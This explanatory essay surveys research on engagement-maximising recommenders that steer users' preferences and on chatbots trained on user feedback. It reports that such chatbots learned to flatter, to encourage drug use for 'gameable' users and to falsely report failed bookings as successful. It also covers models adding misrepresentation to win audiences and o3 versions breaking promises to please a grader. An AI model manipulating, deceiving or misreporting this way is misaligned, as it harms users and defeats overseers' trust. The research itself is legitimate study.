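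Suppose 1% of users value niche items at 99 and everyone else values them at −1, while everybody values popular items at 1. A user shown two popular items already chooses one about 84% of the time. Finding a niche fan can therefore add at most 16 percentage points of engagement, but it adds nearly 100 points of value. Looking for fans also means showing everyone else items they don't want. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, maximising engagement means never showing niche items.

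A mixed policy, by comparison, starts by showing one item of each kind and then drops the niche items for people who don't seem to want them. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gives users 51% more value for 1.2% less engagement. At 0.99, it gives them 53% more value for 0.12% less engagement. A few people who benefit enormously account for most of the increase, so the average overstates what a typical user gains. Under the first policy, users chose sincerely, but the company never offered them the choice that would have revealed what they loved.

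### Would dissatisfied users leave?

The other half of the defence is that people abandon products that are bad for them, so a company that pursues engagement must keep its users satisfied. The inconsistent-preferences model partly supports this, because a user who can foresee how a visit will go and is free to stay away never ends up below zero. But she can end up at zero even when a different feed would have given her 4.

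Hébert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, reach the same result without assuming an impulsive self. Their user is fully rational, wants information to help her make a decision, and can leave at any moment. In their example, she chooses between two options. The right one is worth +1, the wrong one is worth −1, and each unit of time she waits subtracts 2. If she controlled the flow of information, she would wait for a signal that is right 73% of the time, and her expected net gain would be 0.24.

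The platform does better by offering a signal that is right 92% of the time but takes 3.6 times as long to arrive on average. The user's expected gain falls to 0.02, but she stays because that is still better than guessing. At the platform's optimum, she is no better off than if she had never used it, because her freedom to leave only requires the platform to make staying no worse than leaving.

This result assumes that the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and can present information in any form. Hébert and Zhong show that limits on the available signals can leave her with some of the benefit. In certain cases, she gets all the benefit if information can only change her mind gradually. Real platforms face such limits, so the theorem is better read as describing the outcome that companies approach as their data and control improve.

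Users can also respond without leaving, by refusing to open the things they don't want more of. Shirali (2025) analyses what this requires in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. Suppose a user watches a tempting video for ten minutes and a useful one for two. A system that maximises minutes will prefer to show her the useful video only if she opens the tempting one less than a fifth of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The system steers everyone else towards the tempting videos. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to register disapproval, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look.

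### When leaving corrects the measure

Whether departures make engagement a better proxy depends partly on how quickly users leave. In the simplified example, sessions last two items on the first feed and ten on the second. If people visit once a day, and 1% of the first feed's users and 10% of the second's quit permanently after each session, the first feed's users view an average of 200 items each before quitting and the second's view 100. Total engagement is then higher for the better feed. If fewer than 5% quit the second feed after each session, it gets more total engagement over any period, even though its users still lose two points a visit.

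The company also has to count items over a long enough period. With the original quitting rates, a one-week test would show about 52 items per user for the worse feed and 14 for the better one. The better feed's total per user doesn't exceed the worse feed's until day 69.

People also need better alternatives, which raise W in the inconsistent-preferences model. In the example with v = 3, raising W from 1 to 1.5 lowers the most moreishness the user will tolerate from 0.8 to 0.67, and the longest session the company can get falls from six items to four. She still gains nothing over her alternative, but that alternative is now worth more.

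A rival app may be no better. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a review of research on manipulative design, finds that academics disagree about the role of competition. Some blame weak competition, since users have invested in their existing platforms and have poor options elsewhere. Others think fierce competition forces companies to exploit people's biases or lose out to rivals that do.

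In the formal model in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022), competition has an ambiguous effect on users' wellbeing when platforms depend on data from those same users. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), which also uses a formal model, an app that turns to addictive content gets longer but fewer sessions, and its competitor may respond by showing fewer adverts, which improves the competitor's product.

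At Bing, Kohavi and colleagues concluded that experiments should aim to increase sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. They couldn't use the number of users, because experimenters fix the size of each group in advance. Queries per session was also a poor measure, because people search more when the results are bad.

Sessions per user is a sensible measure for a search engine, which people mostly open because they have a question. It works less well for an app that people open out of habit or because of a notification. In the model, return visits are a trustworthy measure because the reflective self decides whether to visit. If the impulsive self makes that decision too, return visits are no more trustworthy than session length.

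## When does a learning system gain by changing its users?

Suppose a video feed can either show a new user what she already likes, which earns a reward of 0.5 in every period, or steer her towards livestreams, which she doesn't much like yet. Steering earns 0.4 in the first period, because she skips some of the livestreams, and 0.9 in every later period, because she has come to like them.

With a discount factor of γ, serving is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) in total, and steering is worth 0.4 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that steering pays when

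0.4 + 0.5γ > 0.5

that is, when γ is above 0.2. At γ = 0.9, steering is worth 8.5 and serving is worth 5. At γ = 0, the learner compares only 0.4 with 0.5, so it never steers.

This feed can learn to change people's tastes even if none of its designers intend it to. It only has to show livestreams to enough people to learn what happens afterwards.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a more general version. In their theorem, a person has two possible sets of preferences, and the system can switch the person permanently from one to the other. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. The reward lost at the start only affects how long the horizon must be. If steering the person lost 10 units at the start,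 an extra 0.4 per period would make up for it in 25 periods.

A short horizon removes this incentive but, as with the bandit that picks headlines, doesn't reward the system for avoiding clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and warn that longer horizons could also reward a system for encouraging addictive use.

They also construct a case in which influencing the user is better only at intermediate horizons. Leaving her alone gives a reward of 1 per period. Influencing her gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two periods, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence gives the higher total reward only for horizons of 6 to 15 periods.

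### Short-sighted systems can steer too

Many recommenders learn only from immediate reactions, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that they may still gain by steering their users. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is the paper's term for a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. It can be a *covariate shift*, which changes who uses the system, as when inflammatory news drives moderate readers away. It can also be a *concept shift*, which changes what a given user responds to, as when repeated exposure makes false stories more believable.

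Either shift can make clicks easier to predict, which raises a recommender's measured accuracy without improving its recommendations. Shifts aren't always bad, though. For example, an effective collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a short-sighted learner should ignore a long-term gain. In one, the learner predicts two numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. In the other test, the learner cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. A learner with γ = 0 should always defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did.

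They then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still counted only its immediate reward. But learners that had been cooperating were receiving the delayed benefit when the outer loop compared scores, so it tended to copy them. With large populations and frequent comparisons, the learners often ended up cooperating. The same happened when the outer loop was REINFORCE, the method YouTube used, provided it added up rewards over more than one step.

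A company's A/B tests could have the same effect. In the livestream example, a feed that steers users loses a one-period test, 0.4 to 0.5, but wins a two-period test, 1.3 to 1.0. A company that ran the longer test would release the steering version, even if the software in both versions optimised only for the next click.

Retraining can also make a system optimise over a longer horizon. A recommender might predict how long a whole session will last after each possible video, then show the video with the highest prediction. It doesn't plan ahead, but the sessions it learns from include the effects of its own later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system moves it towards the policy that full reinforcement learning would find, as long as its predictions are accurate enough. YouTube was optimising session watch time in this way in 2016.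 Real recommenders also filter and rearrange their results, and nobody has established how much that weakens the effect.

Krueger and colleagues found a failure even without an outer loop. They used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward that each action leads to. With γ = 0, the learner ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Because it seldom changed its action, it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. It therefore credited its current choice with the benefit of its previous one. The failure required a contrived start, with an artificial memory of defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Otherwise, the learner always came to defect.

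Their remedy is *context swapping*, which rotates learners through several copies of the environment. If a learner gives something up now, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. This brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most tests and entirely prevented the Q-learning failure. With only ten learners and a comparison after every step, though, cooperation still reached 20% at times.

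Context swapping did not work in the paper's simulation of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic and changed how often they came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Among equally accurate recommenders with accuracy above about 60%, those trained with population-based training had changed their readers more.

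Rotating the recommenders made no clear difference to this drift. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the site had grown apart, so what worked for one set of readers no longer suited another. The same difficulty would arise with real users, who differ from the start. The simulation's designers assumed that recommendations change people, so its results are not evidence that they do. The results do show that an outer loop can speed up the change without anyone altering the measure of success.

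### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a way to look for such incentives before training a system. It has squares for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, with arrows showing what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. The test is to change one variable to what it would have been under a different decision, while keeping the decision's other effects the same. If this would change the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has an incentive to control that variable.

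They prove that, for a single decision, a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. A feed's choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which affect her clicks, so a feed rewarded for clicks can have an incentive to control her opinions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the feed for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model would predict what the user would have clicked on with her original opinions. Changing her opinions would then not increase the feed's reward, but finding posts she already likes still would. The model must not learn from clicks that earlier posts have influenced, so they propose training it to predict how each post would do if offered on its own. Other proposals penalise preference shifts or exclude particular causal paths from the objective.

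The diagram shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. If steering raised the later reward in the livestream example to only 0.5, the chain of arrows would remain, but the system would never gain by steering. The method also leaves out side effects. A feed rewarded for predicted clicks could still change people's opinions by accident.

Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, in which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently than they would under a system that does nothing. This definition includes accidental changes, but someone has to decide what "doing nothing" means for a feed that has to show something.

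### A simulated political feed

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first released in 2021) applied this analysis to recommenders and then tested it in a simulation. Its diagram includes opinions that the recommender cannot observe. For example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

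Recommendations can change these hidden opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks, so the diagram contains the chain that makes user tampering possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the system could raise its reward this way. They say that a system "exploits" it only if its policy makes a recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced if recommendations couldn't change preferences. Finding that users changed is therefore not enough to show that a system exploits tampering.

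In the simulation, a recommender chose 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward of 1 for each click. The discount factor, γ, was 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as early ones. Of the five simulated users, the most left-wing began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. On average, showing left-wing users a right-wing post made them more likely to click on left-wing posts later, and showing right-wing users a left-wing post made them more likely to click on right-wing posts later. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing political views on social media can increase polarisation.

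The recommender used Q-learning. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed mainly right-wing posts until about halfway through, although users clicked on few of them, and mainly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom the rule did not affect, got posts that matched their existing preferences. The recommender used the same three stages with users it was not trained on.

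This result depends heavily on the assumed rule, under which opposing posts could only strengthen a user's loyalty to her own side, and she never changed her mind, got bored or left. It also depends on the size of the effect. In a rough calculation, a feed that has already identified the most left-wing user can expect 12 clicks from showing her 30 left-wing posts. Swapping the first for a right-wing post loses 0.3 of a click, so the swap increases total clicks only if it makes her at least 2.6% more likely to click on each later left-wing post.

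If each right-wing post raised that chance by 10%, seven of them would take it from 40% to 75%, the most the simulation allowed. The feed would then get about 18 clicks instead of 12. If each post raised it by only 1%, the best policy would never show her right-wing posts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder policy, which recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then recommended only the source with the best click rate. It earned a similar total reward, although some of its random posts would have polarised users too. The feed might therefore have lost little reward without deliberate tampering, but Q-learning learned to tamper each time they retrained it.

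They doubt that rewarding predicted clicks would be an easy fix. If a user became interested in politics on her own, a recommender that relied on a model of her old interests would keep showing her too little about it. To update the model properly, the recommender would have to distinguish changes in her interests that the feed caused from those that it didn't.

In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for changing users' political beliefs. The thesis isn't independent evidence for the result, because its simulated users are also based on Bail's finding. Sparr says the work isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that it is possible with current methods.

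### Whose preferences should count?

The livestream viewer may be glad she acquired the taste. Anyone judging whether the feed has served her well has to choose between her old preferences and her new ones. Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which the reward for an action depends on the person's current state of mind.

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He initially rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two periods ahead. The original Bob would want the system never to show him the theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them.

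They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and find a case in which each goes wrong:

| Preferences that count | How this can fail |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection. |
| Those the person has at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing, so converting him pays even with a single step. |
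| Those the person had at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one. |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system cannot help people improve on that path, and can still push them off it. |
| Those of each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | Often the system may only do nothing. |
| Those of the present, looking one step ahead | Clickbait pays. |
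| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person for the worse. |
| All of them, so that no version of the person does worse than without the system | Doing nothing is often the only option that every version accepts. |

Relying on initial preferences can also fail when someone would hate getting what they wanted. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that optimises for his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he is. Using the preferences he would have had without the system gives the same result, because he would have kept the ambition.

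By their analysis, recommenders that use reinforcement learning mostly follow users' preferences at each moment, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of its finished replies comes closer to using their final preferences. A reply can therefore get a high rating by flattering its reader or hiding information. Researchers have since tested this possibility by training language models on simulated users.

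Adding up ratings assumes that ratings from different versions of a person are on the same scale. The natural defence of the method relies on this assumption when it says that Bob enjoys the theories once converted, so the system has made his life better overall. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates them at 25 and 20, and she returns to her original state whenever the system leaves her alone. Both versions of her prefer to be left alone. But over ten periods, leaving her alone gives a total rating of 50, while influencing her for nine periods and leaving her alone in the last gives 185. The system therefore gains by turning her into someone who gives higher ratings.

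The original Bob could try to protect himself by rating the conspiracy theories at −1,000,000. But the converted Bob could respond by raising his own rating, and this would go on indefinitely.

A formula that uses only these numbers can't determine whether the influence is acceptable. Suppose the system is a personal trainer that nudges a tired person to exercise until she comes to like it. The mathematics can be the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would welcome this influence.

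Requiring every version of the user to accept the outcome avoids some of these judgements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. Most of their examples lack such agreement, and it would be rare in a feed with millions of users. These tiny examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would.

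### Do real people change like simulated ones?

The system gains less from steering if the new taste fades or the user leaves. If the taste for livestreams lasted only one period, the system would gain from steering when γ was above 0.25 instead of 0.2. Departures can matter more. At γ = 0.9, the system no longer gains from steering if it makes more than about 43% of users leave for good after the first period.

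*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who respond to being steered, with opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who always clicks on what the platform recommends ends up at a weighted average of her original opinion and the recommended one. If she starts at −1, the platform always recommends +1, and the weights are equal, she ends up at 0. If she gradually uses the platform less, her opinion drifts back to −1, but she eventually stops using it. A related model in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of each user's social network. As one reason to study such users, the paper cites surveys in which people say they choose what to click on strategically.

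The return to the original opinion is an assumption of the model, based on a psychological theory that people revert to a baseline. It also requires the user to notice the drift, and a user who has come to like her new opinion may see no reason to cut back.

Steering can also benefit the people it changes. *Braess's paradox* is a traffic problem in which opening an extra road slows everyone down, because each driver takes the route that looks fastest. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) simulates this problem with drivers who learn their routes by Q-learning and a recommender that steers their learning towards less congestion. The recommender has far more information about the drivers than a real one would. The paper also mentions a grimmer interpretation, in which the recommendations work by confusing the drivers, and confused users are easier to manipulate.

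It is still an open question whether live recommenders gain by changing their users' preferences. YouTube's live tests don't settle it because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, they didn't measure changes in preferences.

Simulations cannot yet show when a learning system gains by changing its users, because their results depend on effect sizes that they may get badly wrong. *UserArena* (2026) compared eight user simulators with a live A/B test of a ranking change on a shopping site. The simulators' estimates of the effect on click rates ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the recorded effect, and the closest was 0.71 times. A lasting change in what people want would be harder to simulate than clicks, since there are few live measurements to check it against.

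## What do controlled experiments show about machines trained on human responses?

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether a learning system can steer people. They trained programs to influence choices in three simple games, then had people play against the programs. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

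Reinforcement learning needs more practice than human players can provide, so the researchers trained a neural network to stand in for them. It learned to predict choices from records of people playing an ordinary version of each game. A second program, the adversary, then practised on this network and earned a reward whenever the network did what the researchers wanted. After this training, the adversary faced other people.

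In the first game, players repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't simply make the target pay more often. The 157 players still picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

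Simulated games showed how the adversary did this. It put the target's rewards on rounds when the player was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards on rounds when the player was unlikely to see them. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target. The adversary then placed a reward on the other square, which they had just left. These tactics were specific to people, and a Q-learning program, the kind of learner that chose posts in the simulated political feed, chose the target only 55% of the time against the same adversary.

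In the second game, players press a key when they see a common shape and don't press it when they see a rare one. This adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about how the player was doing. Players made 11.7 errors on average over 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third game is closer to a commercial product because the adversary can profit from the player's trust. In each of ten rounds, the player receives 20 units of money and invests some of it. The investment triples, and the adversary decides how much to pay back. An adversary rewarded for its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Nobody had programmed it to build trust and then exploit that trust. A second adversary, rewarded for equalising the two sides' earnings, left a smaller gap between them.

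People differ in how easily such a program can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed behaviour in the first two kinds of game and classed 36% of players as resistant. A model of each player's behaviour before the manipulation predicted how susceptible that player would be (|r| = 0.60).

The games show that a policy trained on records of ordinary behaviour can learn to steer people without experimenting on them first. But the first two adversaries were explicitly given the goal of steering, and the players had only a few cents at stake. A company that trains on approval or watch time sets no such goal, so testing whether manipulation would emerge anyway requires a different experiment.

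### A chatbot trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot to get good ratings from simulated users, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. They were looking for *feedback gaming*, or raising the reward by manipulating the person who gives the feedback, for example through flattery or deception.

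Companies often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score replies so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. In the standard model, the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is a reply's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The model therefore predicts that annotators will prefer a reply that scores one point higher 73% of the time.

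Users seldom provide such pairs. They press thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, can learn from those labels directly. For each rated reply y to a prompt x, it calculates

d = log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

which measures how much more probable the reply is under the model in training, π, than under a fixed reference model, π_ref. A reply with a thumbs up then contributes σ(β(d − z)) to the total that training tries to raise, and a reply with a thumbs down contributes σ(β(z − d)). Here z is a baseline for how far the model has drifted overall, and β controls how quickly the curve flattens.

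With β = 1 and z = 0, a thumbs-up reply contributes 0.5 at the start, 0.67 once its probability has doubled and 0.8 once it has quadrupled. Halving the probability of a thumbs-down reply also raises its contribution from 0.5 to 0.67. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

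Williams and colleagues repeated this in rounds. The chatbot talked to simulated users, KTO updated it on their ratings, and the new version talked to users again, until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations were of four kinds, with 28 sub-environments (such as substance abuse or theft) and about 128,000 starting states:

| Conversation | Sub-environments | Starting states | What the chatbot learned to do |
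|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 12, each with two types of user | 76,800 | Encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted to hear it |
| Booking a trip | 4 | 12,800 | Hide a failed booking or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | 8 | 25,600 | Leave out the risks so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | 4 | 12,800 | Agree strongly with users, however extreme their views |

The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the starting states. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played both the chatbot and most of the users, but GPT-4o-mini rated the advice conversations because Llama's ratings of them weren't realistic enough.

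In the booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, which gave it an incentive not to. After training, it often reported that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked whether the user really wanted to travel, or requested more details as if nothing had gone wrong.

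The simulated users often gave their best ratings to harmful replies, so a sufficiently powerful training method was bound to teach the chatbot to produce them. It was more surprising that harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, because KTO can reinforce only replies that the chatbot produces, and the safety-trained model rarely produced harmful ones outside the advice conversations. The behaviour then grew more extreme.

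### Targeting 2% of users

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. The "gameable" users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in conversations with them while treating the other 98% appropriately. It could do this even when the users' backgrounds didn't describe the gameable ones as gullible, so other cues were enough to identify them.

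A hypothetical example shows why a small minority of users can matter. Suppose everyone rates sound advice at 0.5, but the 2% of users who are gameable rate harmful encouragement at 0.9 and the rest rate it at 0.1. Giving harmful encouragement to everyone lowers the average rating to 0.116, while giving it only to the gameable users raises the average to 0.508. Selective harm is therefore the best policy for this reward, although it raises the average by less than 0.01.

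The team also had a version of the model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when this meant misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They caution that the written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the reply, so it is weak evidence of a plan to deceive.

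### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing publicly available safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell only a little.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini review conversations before the chatbot trained on them and remove any that looked harmful. One version of this judge had a general instruction, another had a written set of principles, and a third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. A fourth setup used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

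The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that got through. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. The judge was worse at recognising that behaviour, and users would be too, because they would discover a false confirmation at the airport but might never realise that the chatbot had talked them out of travelling.

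Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem as well. The team used two benchmarks for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice) and one for toxic language. Training on users' ratings often left the scores unchanged. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the chatbot's benchmark scores but did little to change how it behaved with gameable users.

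The main result also held for Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. But the users were simulated, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the team tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to increase harmful behaviour much further. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice conversations were unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action then had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly.

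### Did RLHF mislead human raters?

Repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. For human evidence, Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In that study, Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid 45 people to check models' work before and after RLHF. Thirty-five of them had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and the other ten, who were students, had ten minutes to judge each computer program.

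Wen and colleagues trained the models using substitutes for these evaluators' own ratings. For the passages, they used one reward model trained on earlier judgements of similar answers and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for the simple checks people tend to run.

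| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. With the specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on programs from before training, so the errors weren't due to a lack of effort.

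These findings are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that their evidence "is not comprehensive", since they reran only that setting.

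The evaluators did accept more wrong outputs from those particular models, but the critique undermines the inference that ordinary RLHF produces such models. It also weakens Williams and colleagues' case, because they had cited the result as support for their simulations. Carroll co-wrote both the chatbot study and the critique.

### Competing for an audience

A company may train a model to beat a rival's messages rather than to earn a thumbs up. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each wrote pairs of messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different audience members, chose between the two in each pair.

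One training method kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to imitate it. This is the same kind of selection that Corrêa and colleagues proved to be a form of REINFORCE. A second method, "text feedback", also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. El and Zou tested the results on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories per task, and had GPT-4o look for harmful content. After training with text feedback, these shares of messages were harmful:

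| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

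El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one case, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

The headline figures make the effects sound larger than they are. Qwen's 188.6% rise in social media disinformation was from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's 14.0% rise in sales misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. The abstract pairs the 14.0% rise with a 6.3% sales gain, but that gain came from the other training method. It measures how far the model's win rate exceeded 50%, not additional sales.

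Deception and winning also did not always increase together. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches contained more misrepresentation after imitation training, but beat the original model's pitches only 50.08% of the time. Fine-tuning may therefore have made Qwen less careful, and deception may not have helped it win. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help to show whether the increase in misrepresentation came from fine-tuning itself or from training on winning pitches.

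El and Zou tested one set of sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The gain in appeal therefore carried over from simulated buyers to human ones, but the test doesn't show whether misleading claims caused the gain.

### Siding with the grader

In these experiments, a model might learn particular tricks without representing where its reward comes from. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*: doing whatever seems to earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. This tendency is hard to see in ordinary behaviour because, if the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves users and a model that serves the grader will act alike.

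To test whether the model was following the grader's preferences or the users', researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of it on conflicting information. The first copy's training data included thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents which stated, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies wrote code the way the grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader.

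They applied this to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

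Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
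|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the rate of promise-breaking by 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late one. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

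Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tests by altering them. On one coding preference, that version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points for the version trained to cheat and 2 for the original.

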